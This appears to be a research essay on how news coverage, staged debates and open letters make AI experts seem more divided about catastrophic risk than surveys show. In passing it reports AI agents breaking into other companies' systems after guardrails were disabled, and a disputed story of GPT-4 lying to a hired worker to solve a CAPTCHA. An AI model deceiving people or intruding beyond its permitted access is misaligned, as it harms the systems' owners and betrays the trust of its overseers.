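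The third dispute is about trust in companies. Gebru has suggested that warnings about extinction are a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. A sincere warning can still help the company that issues it, for instance by making its products seem more powerful. But doubts about an executive's motives are not evidence about the size of the risk, particularly when researchers with no stake in the company have reached similar conclusions.

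## How do news coverage and staged debates make disagreement look larger?

Journalists and debate organisers can make AI experts seem to disagree more than they do without misquoting anyone. They may invite guests from the extremes, give a small minority as much room as a large majority, or replace a range of estimates with one number. Confident or alarming statements can also reach more people than cautious ones. The best evidence for these effects comes from other subjects, such as climate science, economics and politics. The evidence about AI is mostly individual cases, which show that the effects occur but not how common they are.

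### Choosing guests from the extremes

In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people, 50 are sure that AI will destroy humanity, 50 are sure that it poses no danger, and the other 900 hold views in between. A producer who invites one guest from each extreme shows viewers only the views of 10% of the profession. If the producer picked two people at random instead, there would be about a 0.5% chance of getting one from each extreme and an 81% chance of getting two from the middle.

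Producers have reason to prefer guests with extreme views, since a debate between opposites is easier to follow than one between two people who are both unsure. But a guest presented as extreme may hold a more moderate view than the label suggests. The host of Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) spoke to "two experts with these opposing opinions" and introduced Daniel Kokotajlo as the "so-called AI Doomer". Kokotajlo put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20%, although he thought some sort of catastrophe was much more likely.

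Telling the audience how many experts hold each view may not fully correct an exaggerated impression of disagreement. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler gave all participants a count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. These participants saw less agreement among the experts than those who had only the count, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from those without one. Koehler's experiments were not about AI, but a two-guest debate about AI also presents one speaker from each side, usually without the count.

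### Equal room for unequal sides

False balance is coverage that gives two positions equal attention although far more experts hold one than the other. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) documented it in 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution. Regular readers could easily have concluded that climate scientists were evenly split.

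Giving two views equal coverage is misleading only if expert opinion is lopsided, so whether it creates false balance in AI reporting depends on the claim. Fewer than 1% of researchers in the UCL survey thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, so giving that view half of a programme would badly misrepresent what researchers think. But in the AI Impacts survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. Equal time for people who put the chance at 10% or more and people who put it lower would reflect those answers fairly well.

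Asking only whether AI is good or dangerous hides this difference. Programme makers may also assign the two answers to different guests, although many researchers would give both.

### Replacing a range with one number

Experts who state a probability often add qualifications, which a headline or summary may leave out. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated a roughly 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. TIME used that estimate as the essay's summary, but Irving wrote in the essay "I'm not claiming precision" and explained that the number reflects several unresolved basic debates.

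Single numbers can exaggerate disagreement because they hide how much two people's views overlap. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk could reasonably be from 1% to 30% and reports 10%, while another thinks it could reasonably be from 0.5% to 20% and reports 2%. A journalist could accurately report that the first estimate is five times the second, even though each researcher considers the other's estimate reasonable.

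A headline can also leave out the probability. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Its full title adds that we "could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". According to Patel's summary, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that such an AI will exist within a year if nobody slows development. The title is accurate, but would have been equally accurate if he had said one in a hundred.

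### The extra reach of alarming statements

People on social media see an unrepresentative sample of what others write. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The study took place in 2023 and did not examine posts about AI risk, so it is only indirect evidence that alarming or dismissive claims about AI spread further than moderate ones.

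Alarming stories may also lose context as journalists retell them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave an example in a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into the story and concluded that GPT-4 could not access the web. She also concluded that a person had suggested using a worker and had typed everything in.

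This kind of exaggeration can make sceptics look more extreme too. An expert who corrects such a story may seem to deny that AI could ever deceive people, when the expert is only saying that this incident did not happen as reported.

### The 2023 Munk Debate

Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes one prominent staged debate about AI risk, held in June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for it. Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

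*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) describes a debate in which each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. The speakers then had an open discussion of about 40 minutes and made closing statements. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, while 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the audience voted by email. The first published result was 61% in favour, which the organisers later changed to 64%.

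Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The side that gains more support wins, even if it still has less support overall. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of the similar Intelligence Squared debates, gives an example in which a side that rises from 35% to 43% beats one that rises from 40% to 45%. In Toronto, almost two-thirds of voters still agreed with the losing side. Nobody knows how many people voted by email, so the three-point change may mean nothing. The audience was not a sample of experts, so neither vote shows what AI researchers think.

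The yes-or-no motion hid several differences within each team and some agreement between the teams. The comparison below draws on The Hub's pre-debate interviews with the four speakers and on von Wendt's summary of the debate.

| | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the motion | For | For | Against | Against |
| Could AI surpass people in the foreseeable future? | Yes, possibly within a few years | Yes, but it might take decades | Yes, but with a different design from today's chatbots | No |
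| Main concerns | AI with harmful goals, malicious users, and companies and governments replacing people with AI | Malicious or misguided users, and AI that people cannot control | How to design AI that is safe | Disinformation, bias and economic disruption |
| Preferred response | A pause while regulation catches up | Research and regulation | Careful engineering, and not building AI that cannot be made safe | Regulation |

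LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun told The Hub that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if developers could scale them up to human level. But he expected engineers to replace them with safer designs, and thought people would not build advanced AI if they couldn't make it safe. Mitchell did not expect AI to become capable or independent enough to pose such a threat in the near future. The debaters therefore split three to one on whether AI could surpass people in the foreseeable future, with LeCun on the same side as Bengio and Tegmark.

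The motion also gave no probability, time period or cause, so someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction over the next century could reasonably have voted either way. Tim van Erven made a similar complaint to Scientific American about AI Impacts' survey. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set a high bar by choosing the word "existential". If they had asked whether governments should regulate AI, Mitchell might have sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

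Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, at first wrongly reported that Bengio had put the probability of an existential risk at 10–50%. Bengio explained in a comment that this was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI, from a show of hands at a research workshop where most of the researchers had little or no experience of AI safety.

### The warnings of September 2026

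On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

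In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that Coxon's argument was more specific than this summary suggests. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

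Other researchers soon responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and gave the estimate quoted earlier, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that public agreement from important staff still at Anthropic was new.

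In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the next day, Christiano (2026) saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these were subjective beliefs meant to convey roughly how big he thought the problem was.

Later in the month, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam also warned about future models, in a statement that Kokotajlo (2026) quoted to American senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* partly agrees with sceptics. It describes current algorithms as far inferior to people in important ways, such as how much data they need to learn, and accepts that high benchmark scores may partly reflect the limits of the tests. But Selsam did not think these weaknesses make further progress much less dangerous.

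### How headlines changed the warnings

Some headlines and summaries were stronger than the statements behind them. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) attributed Coxon's phrase to more than one researcher. There was some basis for this, since Hubinger had agreed with Coxon, but he had also defended Anthropic's efforts. The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's statement. Christiano's percentages were for losing control of AI, after which he thought "most people could die". That is not the same as human extinction, and the difference matters when readers compare his 15% with Hubinger's estimate.

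Other summaries left out experts' uncertainty. The summary in Huo's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026) described Coxon as warning about tools that people "will soon lose control of". Coxon was just as definite that AI would soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything", but he presented human extinction only as a possibility. Stanciuc quoted Hubinger accurately but then paraphrased "not clearly on track" as meaning that Anthropic was not on a path to a plan at all.

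These examples don't show that most coverage was exaggerated. The Associated Press report in Fortune kept the word "could" when it described Coxon's fear. A later Associated Press explainer, published by ABC News as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), mentioned that people had disabled some of the guardrails before AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. Measuring how often journalists drop such qualifications would require a representative sample of articles.

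The reach of Coxon's posts is also weak evidence that alarming language spreads further. They came from an insider who had just resigned, soon after the break-ins, and there is no similar but calmer post to compare them with. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge in public attention over the following days, but attribute part of it to calls for a slowdown by chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. By the time Coxon appeared in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), OpenAI had also announced six new cases of concerning or unexpected behaviour by its models.

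### What experts said in fuller interviews

Experts who had room to explain their views were harder to sort into two sides. In *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026), UW News asked five University of Washington researchers how alarming they found the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

| Researcher | Reason for concern | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Franziska Roesner | Companies run complex, connected systems without standard safeguards | People sensationalise security failures as "AI risk" |
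| Ryan Calo | The agents' behaviour is "concerning" | The companies may have had commercial reasons for the timing |
| Noah Smith | The models may have an important new capability | Outsiders don't know enough about the test conditions to judge the wider risk |
| Chirag Shah | Security threats could be devastating and hard to reverse | AI companies may be using fear to distract people from present harms |
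| Aylin Caliskan | Unforeseen problems are to be expected when complex systems interact | None in this answer |

A producer could have made these answers look like a debate by quoting only Roesner's comments on sensationalism and Shah's on devastating attacks. But Roesner also found the break-ins "somewhat alarming", and Shah partly agreed with Timnit Gebru that companies are creating a scare to distract people. Shah did not think that view conflicted with Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

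New Zealand's Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientists, also asked for comments. In its *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), the AI lecturer Andrew Lensen described "two polarised views", that AI will make people extinct or that the danger is all hype, and rejected the choice between them. He suspected that powerful technology companies might be promoting the extinction story for their own gain, but he would also love to see a global agreement to slow AI development. He wanted New Zealand to set up an institute to deal with both existing and existential harms. A headline writer could use his suspicion of the companies to present him as a sceptic, or his support for a global agreement to present him as an alarmist.

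Even an article with a two-sided headline may describe a good deal of agreement. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall contrasted Coxon and Hubinger with people who work in computer security. One of them, Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits, regarded the recent incidents as security failures, but he declined to predict the future and thought alignment looked harder to work on than his own field. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne worried about thousands of agents working together. Both companies had signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence, as had Anthropic.

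These interviews show that one person can hold opinions that would be on opposite sides of a debate. They don't show what most experts think, because the university and the Science Media Centre chose whom to ask. University staff may also be more sceptical than company researchers, as they were in the interviews about AI research described earlier.

### When the disagreement is real

Debates are useful when experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, sceptics' and concerned participants' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe were still more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks of discussion. A journalist who presented only their shared views would have misled readers. A good interviewer can also find out why people disagree. Griffiths asked all four Munk speakers which opposing argument they took most seriously, and LeCun's answer showed that he saw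 a safety problem but expected engineers to solve it.

An appearance of consensus can also mislead, especially when an organisation speaks for its staff. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's rocket boosters opposed launching in cold weather, a presidential commission found. Their managers overruled them and told NASA that the company supported the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Coxon similarly claimed that researchers inside AI companies privately see serious dangers. Colleagues then agreed with him in public, which supports his claim but doesn't show how many others share his view or whether that view is correct.

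Minority views sometimes turn out to be right. If broadcasters had allocated airtime in proportion to expert opinion, they would have given very little to someone who correctly predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2026.

Choosing only typical guests would hide the fact that some experts hold extreme views. Even if a programme invited five people at random from the imaginary profession of 1,000, there would be a 59% chance that none of them was among the 100 who held either extreme view. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of five experts, which leaves more room for intermediate views than a two-person debate but is too small to show how common each view is. A broadcaster could invite someone with an unusual warning, tell viewers roughly how many experts agree, and ask the guest what evidence the others have missed.

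## Do people misjudge how far others disagree?

People tend to overestimate how far apart the two sides of a political dispute are, an error psychologists call false polarization. AI researchers have made related mistakes about their colleagues' views, although they accurately judged opinion on some of their biggest controversies. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers who are worried about AI and those who are sceptical misjudge each other in the same way.

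To measure false polarization, researchers ask members of two groups for their own views and for a guess at each group's average view. They then compare the real gap between the averages with the guessed gap. If two groups differ by 2 points on a seven-point scale but their members guess 4, then 2 points of the guessed gap are real disagreement and the other 2 are false polarization.

### Two experiments at Stanford

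*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) tested whether American students misjudged how far others disagreed with them. In the first study, 66 students who were strongly pro-choice and 22 who were strongly pro-life considered what would happen if the courts restricted abortion. All of the pro-choice students and 82% of the pro-life students thought more women would die from illegal abortions, a gap of 18 points. The pro-choice students guessed the gap was 61 points, and the pro-life students guessed 42.

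The second study concerned the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man hit by a car in 1986 as he fled white pursuers in the New York neighbourhood of Howard Beach. The researchers gave 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students the same one-page summary and asked how far they believed various statements about the case. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a harsher view of the pursuers.

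| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Liberals' guesses | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Conservatives' guesses | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Neutral students' guesses | 74 | 33 | 41 |

All three groups guessed that the gap was about four times as large as it really was, mostly because they misjudged the conservatives. Each group expected the average conservative to favour the pursuers more than any of the 20 conservatives actually did.

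Robinson and colleagues explain these errors through naive realism, the belief that one sees an issue objectively and that opponents do not. Someone who thinks opponents start from an ideology will expect them to interpret every fact to suit it. The students' answers fit this explanation. Both sides thought ideology influenced their own judgements less than those of their allies, and influenced their opponents' judgements most. On average, liberals rated its influence at 4.2 for themselves, 5.1 for other liberals and 5.5 for conservatives. Conservatives rated it at 3.7 for themselves, 5.4 for other conservatives and 5.7 for liberals.

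The neutral students made the same mistake, so taking a side can't be the cause. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people seldom hear partisans express doubts. Partisans want to defend their side when they represent it in public, and they risk criticism from allies if they admit uncertainty to them. Speakers in staged debates about AI also represent a side in public.

The experiments were small and used students at one mostly liberal university. Some participants may also have pictured a typical activist when the researchers wanted an average. People didn't exaggerate every difference, either. In the abortion study, both sides slightly underestimated how much they disagreed about whether restrictions would lead to more use of birth control and more adoptions. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) later extended the hypothesis to affirmative action, expecting the two sides to have more in common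 than they realised.

### Misreading your own side

Pluralistic ignorance is a different error, in which people misjudge the views of their own group rather than those of an opposing camp. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all doubt that a project will work, but each keeps quiet because the others seem confident. Each wrongly believes they are the only doubter.

The two errors can occur together, as they did when the Stanford liberals and conservatives overestimated how extreme their own sides were. But they have different effects. People who exaggerate the distance to their opponents may not look for a compromise, and those who misread their own group may hide an opinion that most of their colleagues share.

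### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

The best direct evidence from AI is the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to work with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The main results come from 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's leading venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. This is the survey mentioned earlier, which asked about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

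Participants said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what share of qualifying researchers would agree. They chose from five bands, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues used the middle of each band to calculate the average guess.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | +30 |
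| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | −19 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% | −2 |

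For the first five statements, researchers agreed with each other more than they realised. If 17% of a field accepts a claim, two members picked at random have a 28% chance of disagreeing about it (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). If 47% had accepted it, as researchers guessed on average, the chance would have been 50%.

Participants did not overestimate disagreement about AGI. About 58% thought that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field, and participants correctly guessed that their colleagues were split. AGI is much more relevant to the dispute about catastrophic risk than benchmark scores are, so citing only the 30-point error on scaling as evidence that AI researchers exaggerate their disagreements would omit an important result.

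Michael and colleagues found that very few issues were more controversial than participants expected. They suggest that social media may amplify controversy, but also that people who don't know the answer tend to guess near 50%. That habit alone would make any lopsided issue look evenly split. But it can't explain every error, since half of the participants thought most research on explainable models was on the wrong track, while the average guess was 36%. Guessing near 50% also can't explain the Howard Beach results, where people's guesses were further from the middle of the scale than the real averages.

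Participants' average guess about support for government regulation was close to the true figure of 41%, but many individual guesses were far off, with 31% of participants guessing that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues supported it. The 5% of participants who were completely confident in their guesses were off by more on average (20.9 points) than those who were only slightly confident (18.5 points).

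Some apparent errors may come from the sample. Participants were guessing about the whole field, but 73% of those who answered worked in academia, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. The sample probably doesn't fully explain the error for the statement about related sciences, because even among participants from industry, 68% agreed, well above the average guess of 53%.

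The survey predates ChatGPT. Since then, larger models and new training methods have solved many problems that earlier systems could not, so researchers may have changed both their views on scaling and their guesses about their colleagues' views.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) used a similar method in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, with about 125 people who work on alignment. This seems to be the only later survey to compare AI researchers' views with their guesses about each other's views. Respondents first rated statements beginning "I think" and later rated the same statements as descriptions of what their community believes.

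Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues generally did. Respondents also thought the community saw alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most of them disagreed. More than 55% wanted the field to become more multidisciplinary and expected others to be less keen, much as the NLP researchers had.

These are examples of pluralistic ignorance. Alignment researchers thought their community held a more extreme view on AGI than it did. An outsider who relied on one researcher's description could therefore overestimate how far the community was from the sceptics.

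However, the respondents accurately judged which research directions their colleagues found promising. This may have been easier because published papers show what people choose to work on, while their expectations about AGI are less visible. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of the respondents through one online forum, so the results may not apply to alignment researchers who don't use it.

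### How much of this has anyone tested on AI?

The claim that public debate makes people overestimate disagreement about AI assumes that they do overestimate it. Researchers have tested this directly only by asking specialists about their own fields, in 2022 and 2024, with mixed results. Field warned in 2025 that online arguments about existential risk had begun to turn "tribal". But Field asked AI experts only for their own views, so the results can't show whether one side misjudges the other.

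The closest thing to a test between camps is the eight-week adversarial collaboration. By the end, participants could mostly summarise the other side's arguments. People who meet their opponents only on social media may do much worse.

The other part of the claim is that debates and news coverage cause the error. This is an inference from evidence on other topics, including Koehler's experiments on how comments from opposing experts affect how much people think experts agree. No experiment appears to have tested it with a debate about AI.

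Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show a debate between a worried expert and a dismissive one to a random half of the participants, then ask all participants what share of AI researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more. Comparing the answers with a new survey of AI researchers would show whether the public exaggerates the split and whether watching the debate makes people exaggerate it more. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could run a simpler test by asking its members to guess one another's forecasts.

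### Does correcting the error change minds?

Correcting people's impressions of expert opinion could matter because people use those impressions to decide what to believe. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed the gateway belief model of how this might work, after an experiment with 1,104 Americans. In this model, people who learn that scientists agree more than they thought find the scientists' conclusion more credible and the problem more worrying, which increases their support for action.

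*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) was much larger, with 10,527 participants. At first, they underestimated the 97% consensus on human-caused climate change by an average of 12 percentage points. Some then read about the consensus, while a control group read a different message. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

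| What the message might change | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

An effect of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen person who read the message has about a 63% chance of giving a higher estimate of agreement than someone who didn't read it. If the message had no effect, the chance would be 50%. For support for public action, the chance is less than 51%, so although people learned the fact, it barely changed what they wanted governments to do.

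Kahan (2017) had raised this problem years earlier. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs or policy support. The model's supporters replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly affected beliefs and indirectly increased policy support.

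The dispute is about what an indirect effect can show. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of scientific agreement by 10 points, and each extra point is associated with 0.01 more support on a policy scale. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.1. Random assignment shows that the message raised the estimates, but the link between those estimates and policy support is only a correlation. People who already favour climate policy may be readier to believe that scientists agree. The 27-country results show small but real effects on beliefs, which supports the model's defenders, and no clear effect on policy support, which supports Kahan.

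Other experiments also found the largest effects on perceived agreement. When Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus statement in a news article, readers saw more agreement among scientists but did not change their other attitudes to climate change. However, Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found that their messages increased the agreement psychology students perceived among scientists about both climate change and the safety of genetically modified food, and that this increase was linked to more personal agreement with the scientists.

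Telling people that experts agree might also annoy those who don't trust the experts. Rode (2022) describes earlier research in which climate sceptics reacted to consensus messages with anger and counterarguments. But in the 27-country experiment, the messages worked better on people with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists, who had larger misperceptions to correct.

The process may also work in reverse. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two studies of 207 and 755 Americans and found that misinformation lowered participants' estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change, and that lower estimates were linked to lower support for action. If misleading coverage makes AI experts seem more divided than they are, it could have a similar effect, but the climate result also depends on an indirect link.

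The nearest evidence for AI comes from two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Consensus messages again increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people think scientists agreed more, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. The messages were about beneficial uses of AI, so the experiments can't show how people would react to a message about its dangers.

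### Why an AI consensus message is harder to write

Even the climate message is ambiguous. Landrum and Slater point out that "there is scientific consensus" could mean that a majority of relevant experts agree, that nearly all do, or that a poll would find a certain level of agreement. They also warn that counting scientists can make a conclusion based on measurements seem to have been decided by a vote.

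Surveys of expert opinion are most of the evidence on the probability of an AI catastrophe, since nobody has measurements that establish it. Experts who agree that the risk deserves concern disagree about how large it is, so any short message on the subject is easy to misunderstand, even if it is accurate.

| Possible message | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| More than three-quarters of surveyed AI specialists think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | More than three-quarters expect a catastrophe |
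| The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey saw a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad | Researchers agree that the risk is about 5% |
| Most AI researchers in that survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones | Most saw no serious risk |

The climate message is also more likely to shift average opinion because most people who misjudge the consensus underestimate it, as 72% did in the 27-country experiment. Nobody knows whether the public overestimates or underestimates how worried AI researchers are, and there may be many people in each group. If so, an accurate message would make some people more worried and others less, and its average effect could be close to zero even if it corrected everyone's mistake.

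Telling people how serious experts consider a problem may not help either. Some participants in the climate experiment also learned that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but they were no more worried or supportive of public action than those who read only the 97% figure.

A fair message about AI would have to include who was surveyed, when, and how widely their estimates varied. For example, it could include that half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, more than a third saw at least a 10% chance, and most still expected things to go well. Such a message is much harder to remember than "97% of climate scientists agree", and nobody has tested what people would conclude from it.

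## Which rules for AI do experts of different views support?

AI experts with very different views support testing AI systems before release, auditing them independently and reporting safety incidents. They are more divided over whether to slow or stop the most advanced work, and over what companies should tell governments and competitors. Four public statements since 2023 show what particular experts are willing to sign, but surveys better indicate how many experts agree.

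### What the four statements asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter that started the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and people could keep using existing products.

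The open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch (Fortune, 2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies most likely to be training such systems, did not sign. Timnit Gebru and the letter's other critics wanted laws against present harms instead of a pause.

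Two months later, the heads of all three companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without specifying how. The aim was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously, according to the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement. Hinton, Bengio and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no leaders of Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, did.

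In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A scientist who signed the institute's statement stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

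The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how many would have to agree. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problems soon could sign it expecting a short delay, while someone who thinks they never will could sign it expecting a permanent ban.

By the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute had collected almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included AI scientists such as Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice and the singer Kate Bush. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but neither of the two AI executives the institute highlighted led one of those companies.

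Only employees of leading AI companies could sign the most recent statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). It warns that once AI automates AI research, systems may improve faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible.

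The statement signed by AI workers does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that companies wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could hold all of them to the same rules and check that a slowdown was happening. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

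Their comments show that they supported the same request for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, commenting on a later version of *Pacing the Frontier*, warns that the plan will work only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

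The governments that would have to cooperate have been less enthusiastic about slowing down. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted the US Treasury Secretary ruling out a pause because China would not join it. China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

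### How the request changes who signs

The two statements from 2023 make the best comparison because they came out only two months apart. The heads of the three leading companies publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction, but they did not sign a request to stop training larger models. Potential signatories can therefore care as much about what a statement asks for as about the danger it describes.

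In 2026, some of the same people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for preparations for a slowdown. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The more modest request probably helped to attract them, and three years of rapid progress may have helped too. The statement also came out soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By September, several chief executives were calling for a slowdown themselves.

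Surveys also find that more researchers acknowledge a risk than support slowing down. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who wanted more priority for safety research outnumbered those who felt most optimistic about slower progress by two to one. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw automated AI research as a severe risk, but they disagreed about how to govern it.

### Why signatures can't show what share of experts agree

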